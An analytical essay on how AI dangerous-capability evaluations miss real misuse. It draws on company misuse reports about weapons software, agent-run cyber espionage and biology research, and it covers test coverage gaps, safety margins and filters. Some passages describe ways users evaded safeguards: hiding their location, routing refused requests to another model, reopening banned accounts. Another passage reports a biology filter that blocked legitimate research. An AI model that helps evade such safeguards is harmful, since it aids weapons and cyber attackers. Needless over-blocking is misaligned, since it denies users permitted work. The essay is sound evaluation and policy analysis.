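Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, is one of the most detailed public accounts of AI misuse. It covers misuse ranging from dating fraud to weapons development, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

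### Who asks for help

Six of the cases involve conventional weapons. In four of them, people who already had the hardware and relevant expertise used Claude to develop weapons software. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers for its rocket and missile programmes. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. In CSIS's terms, this group already had most of the rungs of its ladder, so evaluators would learn little about it from a trial with novices. If they asked a model each question only once, they would also miss the help the group wanted after the test-firing.

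The cyberattackers ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups to lone criminals. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used AI at every stage, including reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a system. Rodriguez and colleagues had found that cyber tests neglected those three stages.

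Anthropic also argues that an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because one person with AI can run a campaign that recently needed a skilled team. If so, a designer who judges attackers' skill by the quality of their attacks will now tend to overestimate it. Observed misuse shows that attackers find a model useful, but it does not measure uplift because it has no comparison group. In Anthropic's records, for example, one criminal went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and nobody knows how long the same person would have taken without Claude.

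Less skilled attackers use chatbots too, sometimes for help that has little to do with dangerous capabilities. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. An evaluation designer who counted every attack involving a chatbot would include many cases like this one, where the chatbot helped with writing.

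### Scientists who already have laboratories

Most of the biological threat models described so far centre on novices. The five biology cases that Anthropic published all involve working scientists.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful | Editing of later research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
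| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Data analysis and study design | Blocked this work on stronger models, which left only two weaker ones |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete draft grant application, in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom components and software to optimise them, mainly for new medicines | Help in building both | Let most of it through |
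| Redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes | Computational work and progress reports | Let most of it through |

Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. The same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. The company became suspicious partly because one of the institutions involved was military and partly because users concealed who or where they were. The concealment is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic does not offer its service in the regions concerned, and a scientist there with harmless aims would also have had to hide their location. It is harder to explain in this way why the fifth researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

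Even a sincere explanation from the scientists might not settle the matter. Many researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them its purpose.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, made a stronger claim than Anthropic did, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published evidence does not establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot investigate further. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions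 that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

It is also uncertain how much the models helped. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher received mainly clerical assistance, but its safeguards had limited that person to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much a stronger model would have helped. The much stronger Opus 5 wrote the grant application on smallpox-related viruses, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. It took an hour, which is very fast, but a specialist might have written an equally good application in a few weeks, and someone would still have to do the experiments.

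These cases do not show that evaluators should stop worrying about novices, since a company that searches the accounts of research institutions will find researchers. But tests built only around novices leave out people who are known to use these models and already have what novices lack. Anthropic designed its biological filter to keep novices from making known weapons, which is why the venom and toxin work mostly passed through. To cover people who are not novices, evaluators would need trials with trained teams. Such trials would be especially relevant to Anthropic's separate threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons.

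### More attacks of familiar kinds

Cyberattacks are common enough that officials can compare a forecast with what happened. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had predicted that AI would make parts of cyberattacks more effective and efficient, which would make attacks more frequent and intense. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* adds that the agency expected attackers to use AI mostly to support existing tactics.

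In November 2026 the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents running on software originally made for authorised security testing. The attackers often used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run.

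This supports the forecast and helps show which part of a cyber risk model needs attention. In the risk model by Murray and colleagues, testing whether an AI model can solve harder hacking exercises mainly informs the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed. The British report suggests that AI is also increasing the number of attempts each attacker makes, since an agent can try many ordinary targets cheaply. Evaluators should therefore measure how quickly and cheaply a model finds common weaknesses across many systems, as well as whether it can find a rare one. They should also test cheap open models, because attackers are using them. However, "a marked rise" is too vague to provide a number for the risk model.

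Field reports can also lag behind events. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of November 3, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering. The agency announced the increase three weeks later. The two statements may not measure quite the same thing, but a designer who relied on the first would have concluded that the forecast was not yet coming true, even though AI-assisted attacks had by then been increasing for about two months.

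The finding that attackers used nothing new may partly reflect which attacks victims notice. Martin reports that the current tools are easy to detect, and that the agency warns this may change. A skilled group that used AI quietly to exploit an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in the data. The attacks seen in autumn may also differ from next year's. In December the agency published another warning, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

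### Tests built after misuse

Companies have published few examples of changing their evaluations in response to misuse. The clearest is in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which accompanied the September misuse report. It describes new tests of whether models can link a person's online accounts, use photographs and posts to work out where people are, and write software that steers a simulated drone to a vehicle. Anthropic chose drones because its investigators had found people using AI models to develop them.

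Evaluators usually test models to find out whether a threat might be real. Here Anthropic already had evidence of real use, and ran the tests to see how quickly the ability was improving and which models had it. The models tested included Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

| Model | Hits on a parked, clearly visible vehicle | Hits on a vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings | Median error in locating a photograph |
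|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 181 km |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 37 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 47 km |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 385 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 384 km |

The best model depended on the task. Opus 5 did best with drones, but Mythos Preview was far better at locating photographs. A company that compared a new model with an old one on only one of these tasks could easily miss an important gain on the other.

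Small differences in the drone results mean little. Each model made 60 launches in each setting, but these came from only five trials, and the launches within a trial were not independent because the model kept revising the same software. The tests were also entirely simulated, and Anthropic accepts that nothing substitutes for testing hardware. The published scores have no human comparison, so they compare the models' skill at the task but don't measure how much the models would help a weapons engineer.

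For photographs, the company used results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street images. The game's top players had a median error of 151 km, and the two Mythos models beat them by a wide margin. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene.

Other published responses to misuse have mostly concerned safeguards. After the weapons cases, Anthropic added filters for explosives and weapons development, and it used the biology cases to improve its safeguards and investigations. ASIS International describes an attack by someone whose account OpenAI had previously banned. OpenAI had not contacted the police, because it saw no sign of "credible and imminent planning". The attacker had opened a second account. Afterwards OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would improve its detection systems, but the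 published description mentions no new evaluations. This may be reasonable, since testing the model's abilities would not have solved the problem of recognising and handling a dangerous user.

### Misuse that nobody detects

All these records contain only the misuse that someone noticed. The number of known cases depends on two quantities:

$$\text{detected cases} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share detected}$$

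Suppose a company finds 20 cases of misuse one year and 40 the next. If its detection rate stayed at 10%, attempts doubled from 200 to 400. If a better filter raised the rate from 10% to 20%, there were 200 attempts in both years. The company cannot tell which of these happened from the number of cases alone.

Detection rates also differ between kinds of attacker. Anthropic notes that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often unsophisticated, while skilled users can make each request look harmless. If 100 novices and 100 experts misused a model, and the company caught 50 of the novices but only five of the experts, novices would appear ten times as common in its records. The biology cases could instead overrepresent experts, because Anthropic looked closely at scientists linked to state institutions. At least two of the five cases ended in bans for using Claude from an unsupported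 region. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would have had less reason to hide and might never have attracted attention.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or investigators may have missed something. Restricted access to some Mythos models may also have contributed. A shortage of known cases would not prove that safeguards reliably stop people. *Artificial Intelligence*, a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report released in November 2026, says that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave GAO investigators feasible information for planning attacks. The investigation tested the models' safeguards, not their full capabilities.

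Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that investigate their own products and decide which cases to publish. A company may want to appear vigilant, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in action against the resellers who appeared in several cases. But it also published some unflattering facts, including that its safeguards had let through some of the weapons work. Outsiders can partly check the cybersecurity accounts against reports from victims, but they have no similar check on the biology cases, in which nobody is known to have been attacked.

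Company records are least useful for models that people download, because the developers cannot see the conversations. The chikungunya researchers' platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and a Chinese defence researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran another model on an internal network. Anthropic could describe in detail the work done with Claude but saw much less of the rest. So if no one has reported misuse of an open-weight model, that is very weak evidence that nobody misuses it. Victims' reports help more, because they can reveal an attack whichever model the attacker used.

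Evidence of misuse also arrives after the model is in use. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. A company can still add safeguards to a model it hosts, but not to copies people have downloaded. Designers can use one year's attacks to improve the next year's tests for frequent crimes such as hacking. But the first confirmed case involving a weapon that could kill thousands of people might be the disaster the tests were meant to prevent.

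## What the tests leave uncovered

Records of misuse show what earlier tests missed, but only once attackers are using the model. To find these omissions before release, a company has to look for coverage gaps, which are actors, routes, stages or weapon types that could matter but that no test in its suite examines.

### Gaps on a list and gaps nobody has listed

Evaluators can count some gaps by checking their tests against a published list, such as a public scheme of cyberattack stages. Lists of attackers also work, but they can get long. Zhang's grid has six attributes with at least four tiers each, so it describes at least $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attackers. Many of these are implausible, and no company will test the rest one by one. But a company could say which ones it had in mind, and readers would then notice if every trial used novices.

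Other gaps are on no list, either because nobody has thought of the route or because those who know about it work in secret. These gaps make a coverage percentage almost meaningless. Suppose a company lists 40 tasks that an attacker might carry out and tests 36 of them, so it reports 90% coverage. The true figure depends on how many tasks it failed to think of. With no missing tasks, 20 missing tasks or 320 missing tasks, it would be

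$$\frac{36}{40} = 90\%, \qquad \frac{36}{60} = 60\%, \qquad \frac{36}{360} = 10\%.$$

The company would report 90% in all three cases.

The company can also raise the percentage by listing fewer tasks. If it deletes the four untested tasks, its reported coverage rises to 100%. If its experts instead think of ten more tasks, coverage falls to 72%, even though the tests are as good as before and the company understands the threat better.

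Companies leave some risks out of their safety frameworks and rarely explain why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that most cover two to four broad areas of risk. Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons because research into the likelihood of such harm is still immature. Immature research leaves the size of a risk uncertain, which doesn't justify treating it as small.

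The frameworks offer almost nothing for dangers that nobody has listed. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might find some, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a search designed to find such risks.

### Gaps that evaluators name themselves

Evaluators know less about skilled attackers than about novices. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was unsure how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. It has since tested stronger teams on a harmless problem, using Claude Mythos 5. It paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three pairs included an expert in plant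 disease. Two of the other three pairs beat all three pairs with that expert on both scientific quality and feasibility.

The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, but the exercise had no group working without the model to check this against. The ranking could also easily change with so few pairs, and it did when Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs and a newer model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

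The operational side of an attack gets less systematic testing than the biology. Anthropic's automated tests cover virology, DNA and the design of biological sequences. For buying materials, avoiding detection and delivering a weapon, Anthropic relies mainly on red teamers and planning trials. In one planning trial of Mythos 5, five teams reported that the model helped most with delivery and least with acquisition and production. These are the participants' own impressions, but they suggest that the automated tests miss a stage where the model is useful.

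Chemistry also gets less attention than biology. Anthropic had two chemical weapons experts examine Mythos Preview, compared with more than a dozen experts for biology. Three chemistry experts examined Mythos 5.1. Two of them compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was no better than a simple web search. If one of the other two had agreed with the third, the median would have fallen to 0. Radiological weapons fall outside Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons.

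Specialised biological design tools are another gap, and the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework leaves them out. Barnett and Thiergart suggest in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Anthropic tests something close to this with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Anthropic's models predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly, and in one version of the test they can use a specialised protein model. That version shows how well a general model works with one such tool. Evaluators would need separate tests to find out what a skilled person could do with the tool alone, or with a better one that another laboratory releases later.

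Novel weapons are the hardest to cover, because evaluators cannot safely build a new design to test it. Anthropic says it could not empirically validate the biological designs Mythos 5 produced, so it has to rely partly on experts' opinions of written plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, points out that a company's users will probably discover abilities the company missed. This is an advantage of releasing models gradually, but a user who discovers a new route to a weapon may be an attacker with no reason to report it.

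### Why tests cannot rule out misuse by a state

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that some gaps will remain however carefully evaluators work. Their argument about misuse has four premises:

1. Tests can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than every relevant attacker at finding harmful uses of the model.
2. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, who lack money and expertise.
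3. Evaluators may not be able to match a state, which can have plenty of both.
4. Evaluators cannot check whether they match a state, because its full abilities are classified and public information supports only limited guesses.

Tests cannot rule out all misuse. If evaluators try to cause harm with a model and fail, an amateur would probably fail too, but a state might succeed.

The first premise is demanding but hard to reject, since an attacker needs only one route that the evaluators missed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can have an advantage. A company can let them test a version of the model without safeguards, or train a version specifically for dangerous tasks, and attackers normally have neither. The advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights or an attacker steals them. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined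 attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards.

There is good evidence that one team can get far more out of a model than another. In a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations underestimate models in this way or overlook important threats, so even the reassurance about amateurs holds only for much better tests than today's.

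The best objection to Barnett and Thiergart's argument, which they raise themselves, is that states may need AI least. A government with its own weapons scientists or hackers might find it easier to use them than to spend heavily on drawing dangerous abilities out of a chatbot. Barnett and Thiergart say this holds for models that do not greatly exceed human ability. The objection fails if a model offers something new or saves enough money to be worth the effort. It can also fail for a model that is worse than a person but can carry out attacks on a scale that people could not.

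The reply is much weaker now for hacking. The espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI at every stage of its operations, so it evidently thought the effort was worthwhile.

The evidence in biology is more mixed. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. In a test of predicting how biological sequences behave, the model scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. But it was weak at original ideas and at recovering from serious errors, and every plan in the planning trial had critical gaps. A state would still need its own specialists, but even one that could succeed without AI may want to finish sooner or share the secret with fewer people.

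Anthropic also finds that getting the best scientific work out of its models takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and, often, repeated attempts. A state programme can supply all of these for years. A few experts working with a model for a few days will probably get less out of it, as Barnett and Thiergart predict in their third premise. The reply is still somewhat persuasive for wholly new biological weapons, mainly because the models remain poor at inventing them.

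### What outsiders can check

Outside reviewers might notice gaps that a company missed, but first they need to know what the company tested. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, would help. Its criteria include whether a report links each test to a threat model, gives an example question, and states what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. They also cover how long the company allowed to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement instead.

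The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. Version 1 also concentrates on chemical and biological question sets, with only preliminary guidance on human trials. Its checklist would make listed gaps easier to count, because readers could see which threat model each test addresses, but it has no item on which threats the company left untested.

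Reviewers also need access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get little information and only days to work. UK AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most evaluators can only put questions to a model and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

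| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Some of its internal workings | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
| 3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the results |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and more time lets them design tests for the particular model. With less than a week, they will mostly run existing tests, which cover dangers that somebody has already listed. The drawbacks are staff time at the company, possible delays to a release, and the risk that an evaluator leaks trade secrets or ways past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with audit methods from other industries,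 such as temporary accounts and a dedicated staff member to coordinate the work.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based only on published evidence, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but notes that this judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that human participants in the biological sequence test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. Anthropic gave outside groups a version of the model to assess some other risks, such as those from AI acting autonomously, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks.

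Companies' written commitments are also weak. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

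These scores measure what companies promise in one type of document, which may differ from what they do. A company with careful internal testing and a vague framework would score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. Some results are out of date because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

### Stopping short of the threshold

A company that cannot measure danger precisely can act before a model reaches the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the dangerous level of ability and within a margin below it, to see how close models are getting. If a company thinks a score of 80% on some test would be dangerous, it might treat 60% as a warning and start preparing safeguards. Google DeepMind did roughly this when Gemini 3 Pro reached a warning level for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold.

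A margin has to allow for progress between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind's original 2024 framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, and after every three months of further training. Its warning tests were meant to include enough margin for any gains a model might make in between.

The safety margin a company needs depends on how predictable progress is. Shah and colleagues cite research that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when training used ten times as much computing power. A company that tested only once per tenfold increase in computing power would therefore need a margin of about 20 points to cover the forecast error. The margin might have to be wider for tests of dangerous capabilities, which are usually narrower than those benchmarks, because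 Shah and colleagues note that scores on individual tasks are often harder to predict.

They think margins can work as long as sudden gains are not too large, frequent or general. A jump in one narrow skill matters less if an attacker still lacks the others. In their survey of past results, models rarely went from guessing to over 90% on a task in one step. But they concede that less predictable progress requires wider margins, and that if progress were completely unpredictable, no company could afford adequate protection.

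Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind these margins "poorly supported". A margin gives warning only if some milder ability appears well before the dangerous one and evaluators test for it in time. The gap between the two could be small enough for a model to cross between rounds of testing, or the same improvement could produce both abilities at once. Project Naptime raised a model's score from 5% to 71% without retraining it, and a 20-point margin would have given no warning of that increase.

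The width of a margin is a guess, because the company lacks much the same information it would need to set the threshold. It would have to know how much more an attacker could get out of the model than its own testers did, and how much ability the attack requires. A margin still helps if the company is more likely to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it, but a precise figure such as 20 points can make the protection look better founded than it is.

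### Safeguards without proof of danger

Companies can also add safeguards without deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Those safeguards covered only certain tasks related to CBRN weapons.

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, although it says this is difficult to judge with full confidence. It concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but still restricted access to some of their biological abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in these fields have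 to apply.

When the relevant protections are already in place, the decision depends less on a test score that nobody fully trusts, but the company also has less reason to investigate that score. Anthropic says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold in such cases. This saves effort, but outsiders learn less about how dangerous the model would be if the protections failed.

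Legitimate users bear much of the burden. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, even when someone only wanted to understand a laboratory result. Anthropic deliberately made the filter cover a margin of questions that were very likely harmless. In August, after narrowing the filter, Anthropic measured about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model in its own tests, but Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

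Precaution can be worthwhile even when a disaster is very unlikely. Suppose a company thinks a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as the safeguards that would prevent it. Adding the safeguards is then worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is greater than 1 in 10,000, and no current test can rule out a risk that small. But the same reasoning could justify blocking nearly anything, so a company has to decide where to stop by judging how likely misuse is and how much good the blocked research would do. Critics can fairly call this another guess, but a company can correct a filter that is too broad, as Anthropic did within months, and it could not undo a biological attack.

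Safeguards can also have coverage gaps. Like a test, a filter for known weapons may miss a new kind. A broader filter catches more unlisted threats but also blocks more harmless work. And a filter protects only the conversations it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on its models. Tests of the models' abilities would not have revealed this, because the fault was in which conversations the company filtered.
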